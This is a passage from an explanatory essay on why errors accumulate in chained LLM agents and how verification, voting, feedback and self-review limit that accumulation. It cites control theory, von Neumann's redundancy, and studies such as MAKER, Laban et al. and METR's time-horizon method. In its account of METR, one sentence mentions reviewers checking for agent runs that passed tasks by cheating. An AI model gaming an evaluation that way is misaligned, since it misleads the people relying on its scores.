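where ρ is less than 1 and the noise vanishes if the amount of verified data keeps growing. With ρ at 0.9, for example, the first term shrinks by more than 98% in 20 rounds. The model therefore ends up believing what the verifier believes. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model may improve for a while and then level off or get worse.

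Yi and colleagues then trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. Without a verifier, the images degraded badly. When a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the best tenth each round, the generator's error score improved to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Generators with weaker verifiers stopped improving early or got worse. In a test on news summaries, a small language model improved and then levelled off when it retrained on the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched human ones. Without the filter, its score stayed around the starting level for 15 rounds, so unfiltered retraining doesn't always cause collapse.

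Filtering does not always prevent decline. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that models trained on a constant amount of reward-filtered data each round improved at first and then declined. Models trained on growing amounts generally sustained their performance better, although some also declined.

All this supports the practical advice of Wang and colleagues, who also propose an outside verifier. They compare it to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that creates order by sorting molecules. The agents' own filter cannot do the same job, because it uses only information the agents already have.

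### What "system entropy" measures

A June 2026 paper claims a law of rising entropy for agents at run time. Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, defines "system entropy" as

S = w₁(1 − C) + w₂(1 − A) + w₃(1 − K),

where C is the share of information that survives being passed between agents, A is accuracy on tasks and K is consistency from one session to the next. Each lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. S is therefore a score for how badly a system is doing, and it has no connection with Shannon entropy or with heat.

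Liu claims that S grows exponentially, as S₀e^(αt). That can't go on for long, because S can't exceed 1. At the paper's estimated α of 0.0046 per round, S grows tenfold in 500 rounds, so a system that started at 0.1 would reach 1 by then. A chart elsewhere in the paper gives α as 0.040 for an unprotected system and 0.008 for a fully protected one, so even the protected system would decay faster than the main estimate implies.

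The paper's measurements fit LeCun's formula better than they fit exponential growth in errors. The consistency of data passed along a pipeline was 100% after one hop, 87.4% after two, 74.1% after three, 51.8% after five and 23.5% after ten. If the shortfall from 100% grew exponentially, it would multiply by the same factor at every hop. It doubled between the second and third hops but grew by only about 10% per hop between the fifth and the tenth. LeCun's formula, with an error rate of 15% for each hop after the first, gives 85%, 72%, 52% and 23% for Liu's last four measurements.

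Agents do lose information when they pass it along without checking it, and compounding describes the loss well. Liu, who works for a Shanghai technology company, has designed a remedy, a fixed protocol that confirms each message between agents. In his relay tests, the protocol raised the share of information that survived from 85–96% to 100%.

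## The argument that feedback stops errors accumulating

LeCun's formula describes an agent that never recovers from a mistake. If the agent has a modest chance of recovering at each step, its chance of being on course stops falling as the task gets longer and settles at a fixed level. Two older results from control theory cover how much a controller gains by measuring the thing it controls and how fast it has to measure. Both are proven, but they concern coins, chaotic equations and unstable machines, and they apply only partly to language models.

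### Recovery in a two-state model

Miranda's proposed alternative to LeCun's formula has two states, on course and off course. At each step, an agent on course goes wrong with probability p, and an agent off course recovers with probability r. If cₜ is the probability of being on course after t steps, then

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − p)cₜ + r(1 − cₜ).

The probability stops changing when cₜ₊₁ equals cₜ, which happens at r/(p + r). An agent that starts on course approaches that level as

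cₜ = r/(p + r) + [p/(p + r)](1 − p − r)ᵗ.

With p at 1% and no recovery, only 0.7% of runs are still on course after 500 steps. With r at 20%, about 95% are on course at any time, whether the task has 50 steps or 50,000. A mistake then lasts five steps on average, and the next one starts about 100 steps after the recovery. Even with r at 1%, half the runs are on course.

The 95% refers to a single moment. Only 0.7% of runs still get through all 500 steps without a mistake. Mistakes along the way hardly matter for a program that only has to work once it is finished, but they matter a great deal for an agent that emails customers as it goes.

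Some mistakes are also impossible to undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third state for runs that have failed for good. In its illustration, a clean run picks up an error with probability 3% per step, and a run with an error fails for good with probability 5% per step. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With a recovery rate of 25% per step, about 60% do, because five in six errors are fixed before they become fatal. But the share of surviving runs still falls exponentially, to about 10% by 500 steps. Recovery slows the decline, but it can keep the success rate level only if no error is fatal.

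The model also assumes that r stays the same however badly the run is going. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Failed edits are probably more common on hard tasks, which may explain part of the gap. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits models of this family to records of agents' runs, and warns that the results are meaningful only if the records pass statistical checks that the next state depends only on the current one.

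### What a measurement is worth

The two-state model takes the recovery rate as given. Touchette and Lloyd ask how much better a controller can do if it observes the system before acting.

Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards and C the action that the controller chooses. The controller removes H(X) − H(X′) bits of uncertainty. An open-loop controller chooses C without regard to X, so I(X;C) is zero. For a closed-loop controller with the same set of actions,

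ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the most uncertainty that any one action can remove without a measurement, whatever the starting probabilities. Each bit that the controller measures therefore removes at most one extra bit.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove this in a few lines. Once the controller has looked and settled on an action, it is no different from an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of possible states. The action can remove at most ΔH_open from the uncertainty that remains, so on average

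H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.

Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took can't be less uncertain about the outcome than someone who does, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C). Putting the two together,

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open,

and H(X) − H(X|C) is the definition of I(X;C).

The words "whatever the starting probabilities" are needed because looking changes the probabilities. Say a file is equally likely to be in any of four folders, an uncertainty of 2 bits. One script moves a file in folder 1 or 2 to folder 1 and leaves folders 3 and 4 alone. Another moves a file from folder 3 or 4 to folder 1, from folder 1 to folder 3, and from folder 2 to folder 4. Either script, run without looking, removes only half a bit. A controller that first learns which pair of folders holds the file gains 1 bit, and can then choose the script that moves the file to folder 1, which removes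 both bits. ΔH_open is 1 bit here, because the first script removes a whole bit when the file is equally likely to be in folder 1 or 2. Adding the 1 bit gained by looking gives the 2 bits removed. If ΔH_open were only the half bit removed when all four folders are equally likely, this example would break the theorem.

Touchette and Lloyd's one-bit example works like the coin under the cup. Turning the coin over or leaving it alone only rearranges the two possibilities, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that sees the coin gains 1 bit of information and can always leave the coin heads up, which removes 1 bit of uncertainty, the most the limit allows. If the controller relies on a friend who is right nine times in ten, the coin ends heads up 90% of the time. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, which equals the information in the friend's report.

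A controller that could place the coin heads up wouldn't need to look at it. Similarly, a software agent can restore a file from a good copy without knowing what was wrong with it. Feedback therefore matters most where no such reset is available.

The theorem covers one action. For a series of actions, Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, report that each measurement reduces uncertainty only by the information that earlier measurements did not already provide. For example, an agent learns nothing new from rerunning a deterministic test on unchanged code.

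### Errors that grow between measurements

A coin stays put while the controller makes up its mind. Many systems don't, and Touchette and Lloyd's second example is an equation whose errors grow by themselves:

xₙ₊₁ = axₙ(1 − xₙ).

When a is 3.7825, x stays constant if it starts at a particular value near 0.7356, but any small deviation from that value grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. After ten steps, the deviation is roughly 60 times larger. Uncertainty about x rises by about 0.59 bits per step, a rate called the Lyapunov exponent, λ.

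The controller in this example can only make small changes to a when x is near the target. Uncertainty still grows under every such change, and even the best open-loop controller lets it grow by λ bits per step, so ΔH_open is −λ. By the theorem, uncertainty can stop growing only if I(X;C) is at least λ, which means the controller must gain information by measurement at least as fast as the system generates uncertainty.

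Geometrically, the same condition means that to keep x within an interval of width w, the controller must measure it to within about w/1.5, because the next step multiplies the remaining uncertainty by 1.5. Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 trajectories and found that control came close to this limit when the measurements were only rounded, but not when they contained random noise. In one run, the controller held x near the target for 100 steps, and x became chaotic again as soon as they switched the controller off.

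The data-rate theorem is a more general result of this kind. Take a system whose deviation from the target follows

xₜ₊₁ = gxₜ + uₜ + wₜ,

where g is a growth factor greater than 1, uₜ is the controller's correction and wₜ is an unpredictable disturbance of limited size. The controller can keep x within bounds only if the feedback carries more than log₂ g bits per step. If several independent deviations are growing at once, their requirements add up, while deviations that shrink on their own need no feedback.

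Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example with g at 1.5 and disturbances of up to 0.5 in either direction. The only feedback is one bit per step, which indicates whether x is positive. Suppose x starts between −2 and 2 and the bit indicates that it is positive, so it lies between 0 and 2. Multiplying by g stretches that range to between 0 and 3, and the disturbance widens it to between −0.5 and 3.5. The controller then subtracts 1.5, which returns x to between −2 and 2. The negative side works the same way, so one bit per step keeps x in that range indefinitely. The theorem requires only that the feedback carry more than log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58, bits per step.

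One bit per step is not enough if the error doubles each step. The bit halves the range of possible values, the doubling restores it, and the disturbance adds 1, so the range widens at every step. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, show that the controller needs at least three possible messages per step in this case, or about 1.58 bits. With three messages and a range of width 3, each message narrows the range to 1, the doubling widens it to 2, and the disturbance brings it back to 3.

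Kostina and colleagues also allow occasional shocks of any size. Their controller regularly uses a message to check whether x is still in the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches ever larger ranges until it finds x again.

The reliability of the connection matters as well as the number of bits. Sahai and Mitter describe a system with g at 1.5 in which each message gives x exactly, but half of the messages get lost. The average size of the deviation stays bounded, but the average of its square grows without limit, because the square grows faster during a run of lost messages than the probability of such a run falls. They also point out that watching the system through the same poor connection is far easier than controlling it, because a watcher's mistakes don't affect the next state. An agent's mistakes do affect its next state, unlike those of a model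 that answers unrelated questions.

### Errors that the checks miss

So far, every error has been visible to somebody sooner or later. Now suppose an agent checks each step once, repeats the step if the check fails, and otherwise moves on for good. Of 10,000 attempts with a 1% error rate, 100 are wrong. A check that catches 90% of errors rejects 90 of those and lets 10 through, so 10 of the 9,910 accepted results are wrong, or about 0.1%. In general, if each attempt is wrong with probability e and the check catches a share d of the errors, the remaining error rate is

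e(1 − d)/(1 − ed).

The agent repeats failed steps until one passes. The formula assumes that the check never rejects a correct result and that each new attempt has the same error rate as the first. With e at 1%, it gives:

| Share of errors caught | Remaining error rate | Success over 500 steps | Success over 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.7% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 8% | practically 0% |
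| 90% | 0.1% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 95% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 99.5% | 95% |

The retries add about 1% to the work, and a check that catches 90% of errors lets the agent take ten times as many steps before an error gets through. But undetected errors still compound, so the curve has the same shape as LeCun's, with a smaller error rate. A task ten times longer needs a check that misses a tenth as many errors.

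This result differs from that of the two-state model, in which success doesn't fall with length, because the models make different assumptions about what happens to an error after the step that produced it. In the two-state model, every later step is another chance to find and fix the error, whereas in the retry model an error that passes its check stays forever. Real projects have both kinds of error. A later test of the whole program may expose a faulty function that passed its own test, but if no test ever gives the function an empty list, further steps won't reveal a bug in how it handles one. How much tests catch in practice is therefore a central question, and it has to be answered by measurement.

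*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a broader version that allows for false alarms and several checks. If a check passes a wrong result with probability m and rejects a right one with probability f, requiring a result to pass t independent checks multiplies the odds that it is wrong by [m/(1 − f)]ᵗ. Without false alarms, two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors are as good as one that misses 1%. A check that passes wrong results as often as right ones leaves the odds unchanged.

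They also tried this on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model had to multiply a number, add a constant and keep the last 16 digits, 16 times in a row. It got 4.9% of steps wrong, so LeCun's formula predicts that 45 of 100 chains would come out right, and 51 did. On another 100 chains, the harness checked the result after every fourth step and went back to the last accepted result if the check failed. This time, 99 came out right. This is strong evidence that checking works when the check is good. But a good check was easy to build here because ordinary code could reduce four steps of arithmetic to a single calculation, and few tasks have such a shortcut.

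Checking every fourth step also used the least compute of the tested policies that met the reliability target. More frequent checks use more compute, but with fewer checks the agent has to redo more work after a failure. Zhao and colleagues calculate that when errors are rare, the best interval is about √(c/e) steps, where c is the compute needed for a check, measured in model calls, and e is the chance of an error at each step. In their test c was 0.874, which gives an interval of 4.2 steps.

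The assumption that repeated checks are independent is doubtful, as it was for the errors themselves. A check that misses a bug once will often miss it again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which repeating a check makes the accepted answers less reliable. A model's answers are right 40% of the time. The check always passes 90% of the right answers and never passes the rest. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing and pass 75% of the time, while the others pass 5% of the time. After a single check, 56% of the accepted answers are right. If the agent instead repeats the check many times and follows the majority result, every convincing wrong answer is accepted, and only 50% of the accepted answers are right.

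Retrying can also introduce errors, because if a check sometimes flags correct answers, the agent may replace them with wrong ones. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) works out when retrying helps. If 60% of flagged answers are wrong, and a retry fixes a fifth of those but spoils two-fifths of the flagged answers that were right, the agent gains 12 correct answers and loses 16 for every 100 flagged. In the paper's own test on 1,319 questions, replacing every flagged answer gained only 8, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The same problem arises with the coin. If it already lies heads up 99% of the time, a controller that always acts on a report that is right nine times in ten will bring that down to 90%.

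### What carries over to language models

The retry formula applies most directly, because it is ordinary probability and holds for any process with those error rates. It is harder to estimate d and to know whether the errors that get through have something in common.

Touchette and Lloyd's inequality is nearly as general. The original proof drew on the physics of closed systems, but the later one assumes only a state, a fixed set of actions and probabilities for each. The inequality would therefore hold if X were the contents of a code repository and C the agent's next edit. However, it sets only an upper limit on what feedback can achieve, because an agent can receive a bit of information and fail to use it, or use it to make the system reliably wrong.

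The number of bits in feedback is usually a poor guide to how useful it is. If a step goes wrong 1% of the time, learning whether it went wrong provides only 0.08 bits of information on average. A test log can contain thousands of bits but no information about cases the tests don't cover.

Counting the bits in feedback is more useful for studying how an agent locates a mistake than how it notices one. *STRIDE* (2026) observes that a pass-or-fail signal in training carries at most one bit, far less than it takes to identify what went wrong. The same limit applies when an agent debugs code. If a bug is equally likely to be on any of about 1,000 lines, finding it takes about 10 bits, and so at least ten pass-or-fail tests on average. An error message that names the line provides all 10 bits at once.

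A deeper mismatch is that Shannon's theory measures what an ideal reasoner could learn, with no limit on computation. The code of the faulty median function already determines that it returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. An ideal reasoner who had read the code and the request would know about the bug, so running the code would provide no information in Shannon's sense. Running it helps a language model because the model failed to deduce the bug from the same text. Much of the value of execution feedback in coding and mathematics comes from replacing reasoning that the model might have done wrongly, so a better model might need less feedback. But no amount of reasoning about the context can replace a customer's reply or a laboratory measurement.

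For chained agents, the data-rate theorem is mostly an analogy. It assumes a deviation with a measurable size, a steady growth factor and a controller that knows the system's equations. A wrong assumption in a software project has no obvious size, and it may spread to ten files by the next day or stay in one for years and do no harm. The theorem suggests that mistakes that spread need faster feedback than mistakes that don't, but it can't be used to calculate how often a developer should run the tests.

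*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, November 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply this body of theory to language models. It treats an agent's memory as a filter, an engineering term for a procedure that updates an estimate as each new observation arrives, and limits how many bits the filter can carry forward. In the test, the model reads a log of events that grant or withdraw permissions and has to answer whether a given service may act now.

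When Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, read the whole log, its accuracy fell from 83% after 8 events to 48% after 256 (guessing would give 50%). It also did no better than chance after 256 events when it kept its own running summary. When it saw one line at a time, it interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly. Guo and Guo therefore had the model interpret each line and used ordinary code to update the record, which raised accuracy after 256 events to 80%. Larger models stay accurate on longer logs. A reasoning model with 120 billion parameters was 95% accurate at 256 events and 87% at 1,024.

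Their analysis of misread lines shows that recovery can depend on the rules of the task. If every new event overrides the last, a misreading matters only until the next event that the model reads. In a simulation with frequent misreadings, the final answer was wrong 13.6% of the time whether there were 3, 9 or 33 events. But if junior sources can't override senior ones, a model that mistakes a junior source for a senior one can make a wrong entry that blocks later corrections. In simulations where junior sources contradicted an earlier senior decision, the error rate rose from 24% with 2 later events to 37% with 8 and 70% with 32. The simulated reader made the same kinds of mistake at the same rates throughout each series, and the mistakes accumulated only because nothing later in the log could overwrite them.

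The bit limits, by contrast, explained none of the results. Guo and Guo calculate that the record needs between 110 and 281 bits, which would fit into 7 to 17 tokens, and the smallest memory they tested had 64 tokens. When Qwen2.5-14B kept its own summary, it had room for 256 tokens and used 171 on average, but it had dropped the permission in question in 72 of 80 logs.

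## The argument that a chain can correct itself without outside feedback

Some researchers argue that redundancy and checking within a chain matter more than outside feedback. The idea long predates language models. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann published *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, on how a machine can compute reliably when every part sometimes fails. One of his designs includes three copies of everything and feeds their results into a part that outputs the majority result.

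The voting parts can fail too. Suppose each of a voter's three inputs is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the voter itself outputs the opposite of the majority with probability ε. Its output is then wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε at 1%, the error rate settles at about 1.03%, however many layers the machine has. By LeCun's formula, a chain of 500 parts that each fail 1% of the time would almost never give the right result. Von Neumann's scheme works only if ε is below 1/6, because above that the error rate drifts toward 50%. Each added layer also triples the number of parts, since the inputs stay independent only if each has its own copy of everything before it. For that reason he went on to a second design, which carries each signal on a large bundle of wires and, like the first, measures nothing outside the machine.

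In a chain of agents, ordinary code can count the votes, so the voter practically never fails. If three models each attempt a step and each has a 1% error rate, at least two of them are wrong with probability

3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³ ≈ 0.03%.

For three times the cost, the chain now reaches about 2,300 steps before half of all runs have failed, compared with 69 without voting.

That calculation depends on errors being independent far more than LeCun's formula does. Suppose one error in ten has a cause that all three models share, such as an ambiguous instruction that they all misread in the same way. The vote then goes wrong 0.12% of the time instead of 0.03%, and half of all runs fail within about 560 steps. Adding more voters can't bring the error rate below 0.1%, because every voter makes the shared errors. If every error is shared, voting doesn't lower the error rate at all. Voting can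 even raise it. On a step where each model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time.

### The running-sum experiments

Sinha and colleagues studied how long models can carry out a simple task when given the plan and all the facts. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. It got no feedback on whether its totals were right. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so the difficulty was in combining the two while keeping track of the total.

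To find out why accuracy per step fell as the task went on, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in a model's history with invented ones, chose what share of those were wrong, and scored the model at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. They made new mistakes more often as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

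Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because training teaches a model to write the most likely continuation of its context, and a list of wrong totals plausibly continues with another wrong total. Larger models were no less susceptible. The finding lends some support to Razied's argument on LessWrong that models do badly once their context contains their own mistakes.

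The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. The harness removed the Qwen3 models' earlier reasoning from the context, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, so they may have ignored the bad examples. Being unaffected by earlier errors stops the error rate from rising but doesn't correct those errors, so a running total that is already wrong stays wrong even when the model adds the next number correctly.

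Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, could not reliably add more than six numbers, while its reasoning version, R1, could add over 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn correctly at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 had no outside check along the way, and if its error rate was constant, it was about 0.01% per step. All these models came out in 2025 or earlier.

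Voting helped much less. When the researchers drew several answers per turn from Gemma3-12B, a small open model, and took the most common one, accuracy rose only slightly. They matched the total amount of text to what the same model would write when reasoning step by step. Asking models to recheck their previous total before each step gave mixed results, partly because the rechecking filled up the context and partly because it introduced new arithmetic mistakes. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, but this suits only tasks in which old turns no longer matter.

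### A million steps without an error

Two months later, voting succeeded. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate set of model calls for every move. Each call receives only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position.

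The harness keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p and there is a single competing wrong answer, the harness picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + [(1 − p)/p]ᵏ).

With p at 99.9% and a lead of three votes, about one decision in a billion is wrong, so 99.9% of million-step runs should succeed, compared with practically none without voting. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion-step task would need a lead of four. Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with a lead of three on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and every move chosen by the vote was correct.

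Some errors were still correlated. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, so the harness discarded long answers and badly formatted ones. When the researchers included those answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. One step took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

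The results most likely differ because the voters read different things. In the running-sum test, every voter read the same growing history, including any mistakes, so they tended to err together. MAKER's voters read a short prompt and a position that the previous vote had already checked. Sinha and colleagues got better results when they shortened the history, which supports this explanation. They also tried voting with two words per turn, which Gemma3-12B could rarely manage without written reasoning, and a vote can't select an answer that hardly any voter gives. However, the two teams used different models, tasks and voting rules, and neither experiment separates these influences.

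MAKER is a closed chain, so it disproves the claim that closed chains must degrade within any practical length. But the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they chose the model and the voting margin after testing on steps whose answers they knew. Under the strategy, each position has exactly one right next move, so the harness can compare votes by exact match. This would work poorly for programming, because two good programs for the same job seldom match word for word. If one call had to produce many moves, the computation needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves, because the whole sequence would rarely be correct. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether important real problems can be divided finely enough.

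The disks also exist only as text. If a robot were moving real disks and dropped one, all the voters would agree on a position that was no longer correct.

### Models that review their own reasoning

A vote compares fresh attempts at a step, whereas in self-review a model rereads its answer and decides whether to change it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that self-review made answers worse. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Under that rule, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%.

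Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses, got 83.0% of the mathematics problems right. A simple vote among nine separate responses got 88.2%. Debate may have done worse because agents that read each other's answers stop making independent mistakes.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asked whether models fail to correct themselves because they can't or because they don't try. He planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, the success rate averaged 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of that gap. In the data normally used to train such models, the typical example contains no words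 like "wait" that signal a change of mind, while examples for reasoning models often contain dozens.

Planted mistakes may be unusually easy to spot, though. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made themselves as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest.

Noticing a mistake and fixing it are also separate skills. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers to mathematics problems as wrong, but fixed only 27% when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and fixed 29%, so it must often have reached the right answer by solving the problem again without noticing the mistake. Slips in calculation seemed easier to fix than misreadings of the problem, but the evidence for this is weak because the models classified their own mistakes.

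### Documents that pass through many edits

Liu's measurements showed that text can also lose information just by passing through models repeatedly. The lost information sometimes includes evidence of a failure. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a single agent correctly answered 73% of the questions affected by a website refusing access. When one agent searched and passed only its final response to another, accuracy on these questions was 52% to 54%.

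In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, the largest study of repeated editing, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography, and asked for edits that can be undone. For example, one instruction splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the next merges them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original ledger exactly. Each edit was a separate call that worked on the previous call's output, and software compared the result with the original after each pair of edits.

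After 20 edits, the three strongest models had lost about 25% of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. Most of the damage came from occasional drops of 10 points or more at once, separated by long stretches of nearly perfect work. Over 20 edits, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one such drop.

The losses accumulated, but more slowly than they would have at a constant rate. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content after the first pair of edits. Losing the same share with every pair would leave 5% after 100 edits, but in a longer test the model still had 58.7%. The later edits repeated earlier ones, so the surviving content may have been the part that the model handles well. Still, none of the four models in the longer test stopped losing content.

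Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Models generally did better on documents with a rigid, repetitive structure and worse on those with a varied vocabulary. This fits the argument for redundancy, because a structured document gives a model more clues about what belongs where. But models also get much more training on code, so structure may not be the main reason they preserved it so well.

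The four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools for reading and writing files and running code did 6 points worse on average than without them. The models could run programs on a document but had no test to check whether its content was still intact. In a follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft describes the experiment as a stress test and says that products can reduce the damage with verification loops, but doesn't say by how much. Newer models probably also lose less. The version of GPT-4o in the study, which came out 16 months before GPT-5.4, preserved only 14.7% after 20 edits.

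### Slips and missing facts

Models review their own work much better when the question contains everything needed to check the answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside feedback in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One set of problems asked for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Such values are hard to find, but a model can easily check them by going through the conditions one by one. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it did not change any correct answers to wrong ones.

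Revision helped much less on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that often require specialist knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 11.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong, ending at 13.5% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about one point. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a vote that used as much computation, so part of the gain may come from having another attempt. Another attempt alone wouldn't explain why models so rarely changed correct answers to wrong ones on the logic problems.

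A closed chain can correct an error if the right answer follows from information it already has, including what its models learned in training. But it can't supply a fact it never had, for the same reason that the isolated agents in Wang and colleagues' theorem can't gain information about human values.

A model may not correct an error even when its context contains the information it needs to do so. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model, process a list of records and number each one with its reasoning switched off. It made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model carried on counting from the wrong number, although every record was still in its context and could have been counted. When the harness supplied the true count before each message, the model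 returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

A chain's ability to repair errors also changes as it works. A ledger contains the correct amount until a model corrupts it. If no copy survives, later models can't look the amount up, but they can work out a single missing amount by subtraction if the ledger also records the total. If the total is lost too, the correct amount has to come from outside the chain, for example from the bank.

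## Whether success falls exponentially as tasks get longer

If mistakes accumulate and nothing repairs them, an agent should be at least as likely to fail in the tenth hour of a task as in the first. The hazard rate is the probability of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far. It is constant in LeCun's formula and rose in the running-sum tests by Sinha and colleagues. If it usually falls, neither pattern describes agents well in general.

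Most of the evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task each leading AI model can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates where it has no reliable times. An agent then attempts each task six times, using tools, and software scores the results. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent passed by cheating.

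METR then fits a curve to the agent's success rate S on tasks that take people a time t:

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/T)ᵇ].

This is a logistic curve when time is on a logarithmic scale. T is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls around it. METR also reports the task length at which success falls to 80%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish much sooner than people do. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because nobody needs to do them in sequence. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

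Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of 12 hours. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that its task set contained few tasks that the newest models failed, which makes it hard to tell where their limits lie. In a March 2026 note, METR also reported that correcting a mistake in its fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

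In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives that model's horizon as at least 16 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November and uses a new set of much longer tasks. Most of the human times in that set are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

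### A half-life for agents

A horizon says where success reaches 50%, but the argument about compounding depends on what happens on either side of it. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute that a person would need. Success then halves with every additional T of work:

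S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work as the steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, meaning it had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person that long. That corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute. The formula then predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had estimated 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error.

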